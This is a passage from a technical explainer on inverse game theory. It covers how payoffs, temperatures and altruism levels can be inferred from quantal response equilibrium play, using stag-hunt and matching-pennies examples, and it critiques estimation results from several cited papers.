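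Pooling more data would only make the observer more confident in the wrong estimate. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016), in *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, point out that many studies of firms pool data across markets on the assumption that all the markets are in the same equilibrium. They propose tests of this assumption, one of which compares the share of time each market spends in each state with the shares in the pooled data. In simulations, this test worked well even with few markets and short records.

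Otsu and colleagues tested data on the US cement industry that an earlier study had pooled, and rejected the assumption that all the markets behaved alike. Several equilibria could explain this, but so could unmodeled differences between the markets.

Another test checks whether the players' choices are correlated. Within a single QRE, players' choices are independent if their payoff disturbances are. If the pooled hunters each chose Stag independently 51.4% of the time, they would differ in half of all rounds, but they differ in 2.7%, and their choices have a correlation of 0.95. De Paula describes a test of this kind, developed with Tang, in which the sign of the correlation also shows whether players want to match or differ. The test can give misleading results when the players respond to something the observer can't see. For example, two hunters who both avoid stag in fog will have correlated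 choices even in a single equilibrium.

Several equilibria can also be useful. If the observer didn't know y, the first group's record would give only one equation for x and y. The second group's record adds another, and together they give x = 3 and y = 1. If the equilibrium were unique, the second group would play like the first and add no new equation. Bajari, Hong and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions*, suggest looking for events that change which equilibrium people play without otherwise changing their payoffs.

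### Predicting play after a change

Suppose the observer has inferred x = 3 and y = 1 from the group that hunts hare at τ = 0.25, and a new rule will lower the hare gain to 0.9. The new game has only one equilibrium, in which both hunters choose Stag more than 99.99% of the time. The observer can therefore predict that the group will switch to stag, which it has hardly ever hunted. A prediction based only on copying the group's past behaviour would be that it keeps hunting hare.

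If the rule lowers the hare gain only to 0.95, there are still three equilibria, with Stag probabilities of 0.041, 0.105 and almost 1. Hunters who adjust gradually from 0.028 would end up at 0.041. But if they talk about the new rule, they might agree to hunt stag. The observer knows the payoffs exactly in both cases, but whether this is enough to predict what the hunters will do depends on how many equilibria the *new* game has.

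When a game has several equilibria, economists usually report all of them. De Paula cites an airline study by Ciliberto and Tamer that gave a range of possible outcomes from repealing a law affecting entry. Bajari and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds all the equilibria at the estimated payoffs. They apply their methods to stock analysts, who may prefer to make recommendations similar to those of other analysts. According to de Paula, the published version of their paper reports several equilibria for the period before New York's attorney general began investigating conflicts of interest, including one with much more optimistic ratings than those given afterward.

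Estimating the selection weights from past data would give a single forecast, but it assumes that the weights stay the same after the policy change. They may not, because a public announcement of the new policy can draw everyone's attention to one equilibrium.

### Estimating payoffs without solving the game

Inferring the payoffs can be much easier than predicting play. In the pooling example, the observer found x from the first group's record without solving for an equilibrium. The observer used the frequency of Stag, 0.0278, both as the strategy the hunter faced and as the hunter's response to it. The calculation did not involve the other two equilibria.

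This idea goes back to Hotz and Miller's *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993), which studied decisions by single agents. Previously, estimating such a model required solving the agent's whole planning problem again for every candidate set of preferences. The logit formula lets an observer convert choice probabilities into differences in value between actions, and Hotz and Miller proved that a similar conversion is possible for other kinds of payoff disturbance. This let them replace most of the computation with observed choice frequencies. They applied the method to couples' decisions about contraception.

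Aguirregabiria and Mira extended it to games. The observer first estimates every player's strategy from the frequency of each action in each state. These estimates, written π̂, then serve as the strategies to which the players respond. The second step is to choose the reward function r that maximises

$$\sum_t\sum_i \log \pi_i\big(a_{i,t}\mid s_t;\,r,\hat\pi_{-i}\big),$$

where the probability inside the logarithm is player i's logit response to the others' estimated strategies. Aguirregabiria and Mira call this a pseudo-likelihood, because the opponents' strategies stay fixed as r varies and need not form an equilibrium under each candidate.

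The method works because a player's logit response is always unique when the opponents' strategies are fixed, even if the equilibrium is not. The model may have many equilibria, as long as the data come from only one of them. Aguirregabiria and Mira report at least five equilibria for one set of payoffs in a small model of two firms entering and leaving a market, but their estimator doesn't need to find the ones that didn't generate the data.

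In Markov games, the observer can calculate the future values from the estimated strategies by solving a system of linear equations, if the players expect everyone to keep playing the same equilibrium.

Bajari and colleagues show how simple the method can be in one-shot games. In their entry example, a firm's profit depends on local conditions and on how many rivals enter. Each firm enters with a logit probability based on its expected profit, so the equations are those of a logit QRE with τ = 1. A researcher can estimate how often each rival enters under given conditions, then fit the profit function with an ordinary logit regression.

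The drawback is that the method ignores some information. In the hare group, for example, it can barely distinguish the true stag gain, x = 3, from a candidate of 5. Against opponents who play Stag 2.78% of the time, the logit response is to play it 2.8% of the time if x is 3 and 3.4% if x is 5. In 1,000 choices that means about 28 Stags or 34, a difference that could easily be chance. But if x were 5, the hare equilibrium would not exist and the hunters would choose Stag nearly every time, so the full likelihood rules out 5 after only a few choices.

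Aguirregabiria and Mira also warn that errors in the estimated strategies can seriously bias the payoff estimates in small samples. They suggest replacing the estimated strategies with the players' responses under the new payoffs and repeating both steps. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010), in *Sequential estimation of dynamic discrete games*, found an example in which this procedure can fail to reach the true payoffs even with unlimited data. Repeated responses have trouble reaching some equilibria. In the stag hunt, for example, they move away from the middle one.

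The assumption that each data set comes from one equilibrium is most plausible when the people in it share a history or customs. If the observer knows which group each record came from, the groups don't all have to be in the same equilibrium, because the observer can estimate each group's strategies separately. Aguirregabiria and Mira also allow for hidden groups, if the observer knows how many there are and the data are rich enough to determine the payoffs.

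Estimation is harder when each market has only a short record and nobody knows which markets are alike. In *Estimation of (static or dynamic) games under equilibrium multiplicity*, Otsu, Pesendorfer and colleagues (2021) developed a method that lets every market have its own equilibrium and does not specify the selection weights. It returns a set of possible payoffs instead of a single estimate. They applied it to local newspapers in the United States, where their tests suggested that multiple equilibria were a real concern.

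When data are scarce, researchers often estimate behaviour in one state partly from behaviour in similar states, which can also produce errors. Suppose hunters in different forests have stag gains x from 4 to 4.5 and start out hunting hare. They can remain in the hare equilibrium if x is below 4.28, but must switch to stag if it is higher. Averaging across forests on both sides of 4.28 would give a strategy that nobody uses, just as pooling the two groups did.

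### Where uniqueness is needed

| Task | What must be unique |
|---|---|
| Computing a full likelihood with no selection rule | The equilibrium under every candidate reward function |
| Pooling records without checking which equilibrium each group played | The equilibrium of the true game |
| Making a single prediction after a change | The equilibrium of the changed game |
| Finding how an equilibrium shifts with a small change in rewards | Nothing, if the equations are non-singular there |
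| Estimating payoffs from observed strategies in one equilibrium | Nothing |
| Predicting one player's response to opponents with known strategies | Nothing |

Some predictions are therefore also possible without a unique equilibrium. For example, if a new hunter with the same payoffs and temperature joins the hare group, and the others keep playing as before, the newcomer will choose Stag 2.8% of the time.

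In Freihaut and Ramponi's experiments, rewards inferred from a QRE also correlated much more strongly with the true rewards than those inferred from a Nash equilibrium. They credit both the wider range of actions that noisy players try and the removal of the selection problem. The stag hunt at τ = 0.25 shows that the wider range of actions can help even when the selection problem remains. The game has three equilibria, but the observer can still infer x from the hare group because its hunters sometimes choose Stag, which they would never do in the corresponding Nash equilibrium.

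## Which rewards a quantal response equilibrium identifies

The observer of the hare group could work out the stag gain x from a single equation because they knew the hare gain y was 1. If neither gain is known, one group's play gives one equation with two unknowns. Most games likewise give fewer equations than unknown rewards, even when the equilibrium is unique.

Players' strategies identify a reward function if knowing them exactly would leave only one candidate, up to harmless changes such as adding a constant. In a logit QRE, the equations relating strategies to rewards are linear in the rewards, so we can easily count how many more we would need to identify the reward function.

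### Counting equations and payoffs

Suppose Row has m actions and Column has n. Take the logarithm of Row's logit formula for some action a, do the same for action 1, and subtract. The scaling factor drops out, which leaves

$$\sum_b \pi_C(b)\big[u_R(a,b)-u_R(1,b)\big] = \tau\log\frac{\pi_R(a)}{\pi_R(1)}.$$

The observer knows everything in this equation except the payoffs. Row's play gives m − 1 such equations and Column's gives n − 1, so there are m + n − 2 in total. A zero-sum game has mn unknown payoffs, and a general-sum game has 2mn.

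| Actions per player | Equations | Unknown payoffs, zero-sum | Unknown payoffs, general-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 10 | 18 | 100 | 200 |

Part of this gap is harmless. In a general-sum game, Row might get an extra 5 whenever Column plays a certain action, but Row cannot influence Column's action, so the bonus never affects Row's choices. Excluding all such changes still leaves (m − 1)(n − 1) numbers free per player, or 162 in total when each player has ten actions. In a zero-sum game, Row's bonus is Column's loss, so it does affect Column's choices. The only harmless change is then adding a constant to the whole table, and 81 numbers remain free in the ten-action game.

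In a Markov game the same equations hold in every state, with the values Q in place of the payoffs. An earlier version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper, from February 2025, also argues that a zero-sum structure leaves too few equations. (It gives the number of unknown rewards as the square of the number of states times mn. The square should not be there, but the conclusion still holds.)

A QRE is still more informative than a pure Nash equilibrium, which gives only an inequality in place of each of these equations. For example, a constant reward function is consistent with every Nash equilibrium, but it is consistent with a QRE only if all the players choose uniformly at random.

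### Different stag hunts with the same equilibrium

At τ = 1, hunters with x = 3 and y = 1 play Stag with probability 0.9406. Both hunters' play gives the same equation:

$$0.9406\,x - 0.0594\,y = 2.762.$$

The observed play is a QRE for every pair of gains on this line. The last column of the table gives the predicted behaviour of a hunter whose opponent always plays Hare.

| Stag gain x | Hare gain y | Kind of game | QREs at τ = 1 | Plays Stag against Hare |
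|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.19 | 4 | Stag hunt | Several | 2% |
| 3 | 1 | Stag hunt (true game) | One | 27% |
| 2.87 | −1 | Stag is dominant | One | 73% |
| 2.305 | −10 | Stag is dominant | One | Over 99.99% |
| −0.85 | −60 | Each prefers to do the opposite of the other | Several | Almost 100% |

The observed play doesn't determine the sign of either gain, or even whether the game has a unique QRE.

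At τ = 1, the games with (3, 1) and (2.305, −10) have the same unique QRE. In the second game, a hunter plays Stag at least 90.9% of the time whatever the other does. Within that range, any change in one hunter's play changes the other's response by less than two thirds as much, so there can't be another equilibrium.

The two games lead to very different predictions if each hunter receives an extra 1.5 for playing Hare, whatever the other does. The probability of Stag would fall from 94% to 11.5% in the true game, but only to 86% in the game with (2.305, −10). Each prediction comes from a unique equilibrium, so equilibrium selection is not the source of the observer's difficulty.

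Changing the temperature would also separate them. At τ = 0.25 the true game has three QREs, while the other still has one.

### What the experiment with QRE observations measured

These examples may seem to conflict with Freihaut and Ramponi's experiment, in which rewards inferred from a QRE created no new pure equilibria. The experiment used only the first period of their Left-or-Right game, where one player gets 3 and the other gets 2 if their actions match, and both get 0 if they don't. To find a QRE, they repeatedly updated each player's strategy in response to the other's until neither changed.

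The paper uses two measures to show that QRE observations also gave more accurate rewards: the Pearson correlation, which compares the reward values, and the Spearman correlation, which compares their ranks. It plots the average correlations without stating them, on an axis marked up to 0.6, so even the rewards inferred from a QRE were some way from the true ones.

The experiment counted new equilibria but not lost ones. The game with (2.305, −10) would pass this test, because its only pure equilibrium, in which both hunters play Stag, is also an equilibrium of the true game. But it lacks the true game's equilibrium in which both play Hare.

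A high correlation doesn't rule this out either. Suppose an algorithm returns the smallest payoffs that fit the stag hunt's QRE at τ = 1, as measured by the sum of their squares:

| | Other plays Stag | Other plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Play Stag** | 1.46 | 0.09 |
| **Play Hare** | −1.46 | −0.09 |

These payoffs have a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the true ones and create no new pure equilibria. But they make Stag dominant, so a hunter's best response to someone who only hunts hare becomes Stag, when under the true payoffs it is Hare.

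Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that in simple games a QRE "ensures that no new pure equilibria arise". Whether this holds depends on the temperature and the algorithm. At τ = 2, their game has a unique QRE in which the first player chooses Left 53.8% of the time and the second chooses it 46.2% of the time. The smallest payoffs that fit this QRE make Left dominant for the first player and Right dominant for the second. The only pure equilibrium of the recovered game is therefore (Left, Right), which is not an equilibrium of the true game.

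The experiment therefore shows that a QRE tends to rule out more bad candidate rewards than a Nash equilibrium does, but the count of equations shows that many remain. To narrow them down, an observer needs extra assumptions or other kinds of observation.

### Shared payoffs and different temperatures

Suppose the observer knows that the two hunters have the same x and y. If their temperatures are also the same, this doesn't help, because the hunters play alike and give the same equation twice. But suppose the first hunter has a temperature of 2 and the second has a temperature of 1. In equilibrium, the first plays Stag with probability 0.784 and the second with probability 0.894. Each responds to the other's frequency, so the equations are now different:

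$$0.894\,x - 0.106\,y = 2\log\frac{0.784}{0.216} = 2.578,$$

$$0.784\,x - 0.216\,y = \log\frac{0.894}{0.106} = 2.132.$$

Their solution is x = 3 and y = 1, apart from rounding.

This example comes from the February 2025 version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper, which gives the first hunter's temperature as 0.5. This appears to be a misprint, because the probabilities match a temperature of 2. At 0.5, the first hunter would play Stag 99.6% of the time. The error matters because the inferred rewards depend heavily on the temperatures. An observer who saw these probabilities and believed that the first hunter's temperature was 0.5 would infer gains of about −0.8 and −12.7, and would conclude that each hunter wants to do the opposite of the other.

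### The reward averaged over the opponent's play

Without such assumptions, an observer can still learn something about each player's rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi show that the first player's policy π₁ in a two-player Markov game satisfies

$$\sum_b \pi_2(b\mid s)\,R_1(s,a,b) = \tau\log\pi_1(a\mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_1(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

The left side is the player's average reward for action a, given how often the opponent plays each action b. The expectation on the right also averages over the opponent's actions. This is Cao and colleagues' formula for a single noisy agent, with the opponent treated as part of the environment. As in the single-agent case, the number V₁(s) can be chosen freely for each state.

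The average reward does not determine the rewards for particular joint actions. An observer can freely choose the rewards against all but one of the opponent's actions and solve for the rewards against the last one. The solution divides by the probability of that action, so small errors can become large if the opponent rarely plays it. In the stag hunt at τ = 1, lowering the guess for x from 3 to 2.9 changes the inferred y from 1 to −0.58, which makes Stag dominant.

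The average reward is enough to predict how the player would act in a changed environment if the opponent's policy stayed the same, but not if the opponent reacted to the change, as the hunters did when Hare became more profitable.

### Changing the opponent

In the single-agent case, an observer can remove the free number for each state by watching agents with the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that, in a game, a new opponent can serve as a new environment because the opponent's actions affect what happens next.

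For example, suppose the traveller who moves between home and an office shares the road with another driver. Under the refundable deposit described earlier, the traveller paid 9 on setting out for the office, for a benefit also worth 9. If the other driver blocks the road half the time, the traveller pays 9 for only a 50% chance of that benefit. The deposit now discourages travel, so an observer who sees the traveller with and without the blocking driver can tell whether there is a deposit.

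In general, the observer can recover the average reward up to a constant if and only if a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This is Rolland and colleagues' condition, with each opponent's policy averaged into the transitions. The second opponent doesn't have to be in equilibrium and could be a program, as long as the player responds to it by the logit rule.

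The theorem also assumes that the player's average reward is the same against both opponents. This holds for the traveller, whose reward depends only on where they are and what they do. It fails in the stag hunt, where playing Stag has an average payoff of 2.82 against an opponent who plays Stag 94% of the time and 1.5 against one who plays it half the time.

But a change in the average reward is itself informative if the observer writes the equations in terms of the original payoffs. Against a programmed opponent who plays Stag half the time, a hunter in the true game plays Stag 73% of the time at τ = 1. This gives a second equation,

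$$0.5\,x - 0.5\,y = 1,$$

and together with the first it gives x = 3 and y = 1. With gains of 2.305 and −10, the hunter would instead play Stag 99.8% of the time.

The same method works in any one-shot game. If the opponent has n actions, responses to n different opponent strategies are enough to recover every difference between the player's own payoffs, provided none of the strategies is a weighted combination of the others. A single equilibrium gives the response to only one strategy. Markov games need further conditions, because each opponent also changes the value of every state.

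### Separable rewards

Another approach is to assume that the rewards have a simple form. Freihaut and Ramponi consider linearly separable rewards, in which one part depends on the player's own action and the other on the opponent's:

$$R_1(s,a,b) = R_A(s,a) + R_B(s,b).$$

Separability is a strong assumption. In a one-shot game, it means that the advantage of one action over another is the same whatever the opponent does, so neither player needs to consider the other's action when choosing their own. The stag hunt would be separable only if y were equal to −x. An observer who wrongly assumed separability at τ = 1 would infer gains of 2.76 and −2.76. In a Markov game with separable rewards, players can still affect one another by influencing the next state.

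Freihaut and Ramponi first suppose the player faces the same opponent policy in two environments. They say that if the matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, the observer can identify R_A up to a constant. More precisely, the observer recovers R_A plus the average of R_B. The observer can then tell how the player's own actions compare in each state, but not which part of the reward makes a state attractive overall.

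They then suppose that the opponent's policies differ and set R_B to 0 for one of the opponent's actions to fix a baseline. If the opponent has |B| actions, the main text requires a rank of 2|S|(|B| + 1) − 1. This is impossible because the matrix has only |S|(|B| + 1) columns. The appendix gives the intended condition, a rank of |S|(|B| + 1) − 1.

No pair of games can meet this condition either. Suppose one opponent goes right 20% of the time in every state and another does so 60% of the time. A bonus of 5 whenever the opponent goes right adds an average of 1 per period to the player's reward against the first opponent and 3 against the second. Since these amounts are the same in every state, the bonus never changes the player's behaviour, and the observer cannot detect it. For any two opponents, a similar undetectable change can be built from bonuses for the opponent's actions and a fixed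 adjustment in each state. Two opponents are therefore never enough to identify the full separable reward up to a single constant.

### Payoffs built from known features

An observer may know enough about a game to describe its payoffs with only a few unknown numbers. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, study two-player zero-sum games in which

$$u_R(a,b) = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\theta_k\,\phi_k(a,b).$$

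The features φₖ are known properties of the joint action, and the weights θₖ are unknown. In a contest between two firms, for example, the features might be a firm's market share and its advertising costs. Substituting the weighted features into the logit equations gives m + n − 2 linear equations in the d weights. Liao and colleagues prove that the equilibrium identifies the weights if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank d. Identification therefore requires at most m + n − 2 features.

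As an example, take a version of matching pennies in which Column pays Row an amount w if both play heads and v if both play tails, and nothing if they differ. There are two features, one for each kind of match. If w = 3, v = 1 and τ = 1, Row plays heads with probability 0.511 and Column with probability 0.261. The equations are

$$0.261\,w - 0.739\,v = 0.043,\qquad 0.511\,w - 0.489\,v = 1.043,$$

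and their only solution is w = 3 and v = 1, apart from rounding. Row's payoffs are the same as a hunter's in the stag hunt, but the opposing interests make the two players' equations different.

This works only because the observer knows that both mismatches pay 0. If they paid a third, unknown amount, the two equations would not be enough. With ten actions each, the equations can identify at most 18 weights, so the features have to determine most of the 100 payoffs in advance. The rank also depends on the equilibrium, so the observer cannot always check it before seeing how the players act. When the rank is too low, Liao and colleagues limit the size of the weights and look for all the candidates that remain.

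In a general-sum game, Row's play provides only m − 1 equations for Row's own weights. Column's play helps only if the players share some weights. Even shared weights may not be enough, as when two hunters with the same gains also have the same temperature.

In Markov games, Liao and colleagues assume that the values Q are linear in the features, with the same weights in every state. This provides many more equations, since the same weights must fit behaviour in all the states. The observer can then subtract the expected future value from Q to get the rewards. The assumption itself also removes much of the freedom to reshape rewards. If some combination of the features depended on the state alone, it would drop out of every equation, and the rank would be too low to identify the weights.

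Liao and colleagues also assume that the transition probabilities are linear in the same features. Because these probabilities add up to 1, some combination of the features must be constant. The matrix therefore cannot have full rank, and the observer can identify Q at best up to a constant in each period.

### Payoffs and temperature

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows the temperature τ. If they don't, they can recover only the ratio of the payoffs to τ, as with a single agent. In a game, each player may have a different temperature, so the observer also can't tell which of two players cares more about the outcome.

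In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) address this problem for zero-sum games with known features and a common temperature τ. They assume that the weight vector θ has a known length C (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The observer solves the linear equations for θ/τ, then chooses τ so that θ has length C. Virk and colleagues prove that this identifies both θ and τ if and only if the matrix has full rank and the players don't both choose uniformly at random.

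In the matching pennies example, the equations give θ/τ = (3, 1), which has length 3.16. If the observer knows that C is 3.16, they correctly infer that τ = 1. If they set C to 1, they infer weights of 0.95 and 0.32 and a temperature of 0.32. With an arbitrary C, the ratio of the weights and all predictions about games with the same temperature are still correct, but the inferred temperature doesn't show how noisy the players are.

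Virk and colleagues compared their method with one that takes the temperature as given, in games where the true temperature was 2 and the true weights had length 1.

| Method | Assumed temperature | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Known length | None | 0.12 |
| Known temperature | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Known temperature | 1 | 0.50 |
| Known temperature | 4 | 1.04 |

The large errors come almost entirely from getting the scale of the weights wrong. Assuming half the true temperature halves all the weights, which gives an error of 0.5 when the weight vector has length 1. Assuming twice the true temperature doubles them, which gives an error of 1. The method that estimated the temperature did well because the researchers gave it the correct length, so it still needed outside knowledge, of the length instead of the temperature.

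A payment of known size can also fix the scale. At τ = 1, a hunter facing an opponent who plays Stag half the time plays Stag 73% of the time. If an experimenter offers the hunter 1 for choosing Hare, this falls to 50%. A payment of 1 lowers the log odds of Stag by 1/τ, and here they fall from 1 to 0, so τ must be 1. Using the payment this way gives τ and the gains in the same units as the payment.

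### Separating altruism from self-interest

Even a player's full reward function may not show whose welfare the player cares about. A cook who passes an ingredient to a colleague may want the dish finished for their own sake, or may want to help. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model the reward of player i in a group of n as

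$$R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here rᵢ is the player's intrinsic reward, and the altruism level λᵢ is the weight the player puts on the others' average intrinsic reward. λᵢ is 0 for a selfish player, positive for one who wants the others to do well, and negative for one who wants them to do badly. The model assumes that players know one another's intrinsic rewards and that each player is equally altruistic toward all the others.

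These rewards are separable, because each term depends on only one player's action. A player's altruism therefore has no effect on their choices in a one-shot game. It can affect their choices only over time, when their action changes the situation the others will face.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing different groups can reveal both parts of the reward. With n + 1 players, three groups of n are enough for everyone to appear at least twice. In a two-player game, for example, the observer would watch Ann with Bob, Bob with Cara, and Ann with Cara. If the dynamics differ enough between each player's two groups to satisfy the same kind of rank condition as before, the observer can identify every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. A wrong estimate of Ann's altruism might fit her behaviour towards Bob, but it would generally not fit her behaviour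 towards Cara as well.

The proof relies on the others' welfare varying between states. If Bob and Cara each earn the same average reward in every state, nothing Ann does can help or hurt them, so her altruism has no effect on her policy. The paper's claim that the QRE is always unique is false for general-sum games. The identification argument doesn't depend on uniqueness, since it uses only the equations that the observed policies satisfy.

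Villin and Dimitrakakis generated random three-player games with 512 states and gave their algorithms 200 records of play, either from one group of three players or from all four groups of three that four players can form. With their best method, the error in the inferred altruism levels was 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with four, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The error in the intrinsic rewards fell by a factor of about seven. A second method, which assumed exact QRE play, had an altruism error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. Both methods also used prior assumptions about the rewards, which can help when the data leave the rewards ambiguous.

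An experiment in a simulated kitchen shows why the distinction matters. Three cooks worked in pairs, and each cook was either selfish or slightly hostile to the others. The researchers inferred the cooks' rewards and used them to train artificial partners with chosen levels of altruism. With records from all three pairs, the best method produced partners that behaved almost exactly as intended, from very hostile to very helpful. An existing method that learned from one pair did not separate the two parts of the reward correctly. When the researchers made its partner more altruistic, the cook working with it did no better and sometimes worse.

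## Estimating rewards from a finite record of play

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the observer knows the exact probability that each player takes each action. A finite record gives only estimates of these probabilities, and errors in the estimates carry over to the inferred rewards. One method is to put the observed frequencies into the QRE equations and solve for the rewards. Another is to guess the rewards, compute the QRE they would produce, and adjust the guess until that equilibrium matches the record.

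### Solving the equations from observed frequencies

Take the earlier matching pennies game, with payments of w = 3 for matching on heads and v = 1 for matching on tails, at τ = 1. Suppose that in 1,000 rounds Row plays heads 500 times and Column does so 275 times. The expected numbers are 511 and 261, so this is an ordinary amount of bad luck. The equations become

$$0.275\,w - 0.725\,v = \log\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0,\qquad 0.5\,w - 0.5\,v = \log\frac{0.725}{0.275} = 0.969,$$

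and their solution is w = 3.12 and v = 1.18.

Larger games can have more equations than unknown weights, in which case sampling error usually leaves no exact solution. Liao and colleagues therefore use least squares, choosing the weights θ that minimise

$$\big\lVert \hat X\theta - \tau\hat y\big\rVert^2.$$

Here X̂ has a row for each equation and a column for each weight, ŷ contains the logarithms of the ratios between observed frequencies, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The method requires the record to come from a single QRE, but the game may have several. The same is true of the two-step estimators in economics, for the same reason.

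For zero-sum games whose weights the equilibrium identifies, Liao and colleagues prove that the squared error in the payoff table is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

$$\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\log(1/\delta)}{N},$$

where N is the number of rounds and m and n are the players' numbers of actions. A hundred times as many rounds therefore cuts the error to about a tenth. The constant hides a good deal, though, because it grows when some actions are rare.

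The method was tested on simulated play in a game with four actions for Row, six for Column, two unknown weights and a temperature of 2. The records ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rounds, with 100 records of each length, and the error fell at close to the predicted rate as the records got longer.

If the rank is too low to identify the weights, there is no single answer for the estimates to approach. Liao and colleagues then construct a confidence set, which contains all weights that nearly satisfy the equations and are not too large:

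$$\hat\Theta = \big\{\theta : \lVert \hat X\theta - \tau\hat y\rVert^2 \le \kappa,\; \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \le M\big\}.$$

The tolerance κ shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the stag hunt at τ = 1, the same construction would give a strip around the line 0.9406x − 0.0594y = 2.762. More data would narrow the strip but not shorten it. Liao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the set contains every feasible choice of weights and its distance from the true feasible set shrinks at a rate of 1/√N. The theoretical value of κ depends on the true action probabilities, which the observer doesn't know, so they set it to 1,000/N in their simulations. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) also studies recovering the whole set of feasible payoffs from samples of equilibrium play, and how quickly this can be done.

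A second simulated game had six actions per player and six weights that the equilibrium did not fully identify. As the record grew, the QRE computed from the estimated payoffs approached the true QRE, even though the estimated payoffs did not approach the true ones. So a good match to the players' behaviour is weak evidence that the payoffs are right.

### Estimating the temperature as well

Virk and colleagues use the same least-squares step but assume that the length of θ is known, rather than the temperature. They prove that the errors in the estimated weights and temperature both shrink like 1/√N, which gives a line with a slope of −0.5 on a graph with logarithmic scales. In simulated games with ten actions per player, five weights and a true temperature of 2, the measured slopes were −0.49 for the weights and −0.48 for the temperature.

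The researchers also tested wrong assumptions about the length of the weight vector. In games with 20 actions per player and eight weights, the true length was 5, and the assumed lengths ranged from 0.5 to 50. The error in the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another, stayed low throughout. The estimated temperature rose in proportion to the assumed length.

This result was inevitable because the assumed length only rescales the estimates. The experiment doesn't test other mistakes, such as choosing the wrong features or wrongly assuming that two players have the same temperature.

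### Adding states and time

In a Markov game, the players' choices reveal information about the values Q, which include future rewards. Recovering the immediate rewards takes several steps:

1. Count how often each player takes each action in each state.
2. Use least squares to estimate Q from these frequencies.
3. Combine Q with the players' strategies and their entropy to get the value V of each state.
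4. Estimate the transition probabilities from the record, and subtract the discounted value of the next state:

$$\hat r(s,a,b) = \hat Q(s,a,b) - \gamma\,\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\hat V(s')\mid s,a,b\big].$$

Liao and colleagues tested this on a zero-sum game with four states, five actions per player, six time steps and a temperature of 2. They repeated the simulation 100 times for each sample size.

| Sample size | Average error in rewards | Average error in the QRE |
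|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

With ten times as much data, an error that shrinks like 1/√N should fall to 32% of its original size. The error in the QRE falls to 34%, but the error in the rewards only falls to 59%. Plotted against 1/N, the squared reward error follows a nearly straight line towards about 1.7 rather than 0, so the error itself would level off near 1.3. This suggests that the reward estimates are not consistent, meaning that they don't approach the truth as data accumulate, although Liao and colleagues take the results as confirmation that they are. The constant in each period that their assumptions leave undetermined could keep the error from falling to 0.

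Virk and colleagues report better results for a game with eight states, five actions per player, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1.5. The error slope was −0.52 for both the weights and the rewards, and −0.54 for the temperature. Their theorem assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities, but estimating these from the same record changed the slope for the reward error only from −0.50 to −0.48.

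Counting actions separately in each state works badly for states that the players seldom visit, so the guarantees for this method require a minimum probability of visiting every state. Liao and colleagues also offer a version without this requirement. It assumes that each player's strategy follows a logit formula with known features of the state and action, and fits the formula's coefficients by maximum likelihood to the data from all states together. Data from common states then helps to estimate behaviour in rare ones. This version's guarantee is weaker because it bounds the average error, weighted by how often players visit each state, rather than the largest error in any state.

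### Computing the equilibrium for each guess

The other approach repeatedly solves the game. For the two hunters who chose Stag 94 times and Hare 6 times at τ = 1, an observer who knows that y = 1 might start with the guess x = 2. In the QRE for this guess, the hunters play Stag with probability 0.804, and this probability rises at a rate of 0.24 per unit increase in x. To raise it by 0.136 to the observed 0.94, x should increase by about 0.136/0.24 = 0.57. Because the probability is not linear in x, the observer has to repeat the calculation at each new guess. The next three guesses are 2.57, 2.89 and 2.99, and the last is already close to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

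With many unknown payoffs, the observer needs a gradient, which describes how the fit to the data changes with each payoff. Implicit differentiation gives the whole gradient from a single solution of the game. Estimating it by changing one payoff at a time would be slow, because the game would have to be solved again after each change.

In *What game are we playing?*, Ling, Fang and Kolter develop this method for zero-sum games with τ = 1. They find the QRE by Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the equilibrium equations. Computing the gradient then requires solving one more linear system with the same matrix. A neural network can therefore contain a game solver. For example, the network could take in the weather, predict the payoffs to poachers and rangers, compute their equilibrium strategies, and learn from the actions they took. The solver has to return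 the equilibrium that generated the data, so the method depends on uniqueness. Zero-sum games meet this condition because each has only one QRE.

In games with several moves, the number of complete plans grows quickly. One-card poker with 13 cards has 2²⁶ plans per player, or about 67 million. Ling and colleagues represent a strategy by the probabilities of sequences of a player's own moves, which takes only 52 numbers. They prove that adding a suitably weighted entropy bonus at each decision gives the same play as a QRE in which each player chooses among complete plans. This differs from the agent QRE, where each decision has its own noise.

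They tried the method on three kinds of simulated game:

- In rock-paper-scissors with unequal prizes, the prizes depended on two observed features, and the method had to learn how. Larger datasets greatly improved the results, but with only 200 observations the estimates could move away from the truth during training.
- In poker with four cards, the dealer used a deck in which some cards were more likely than others, and the method inferred the card probabilities from the betting. Counting the cards would be simpler, but the betting can show what players *believe* about the deck, even if they are wrong.
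- In a security game, a defender divided five resources between two targets, and each resource had a 50% chance of stopping an attack on its target. The method recovered the values of the targets from the defender's choices alone, without seeing the attacks.

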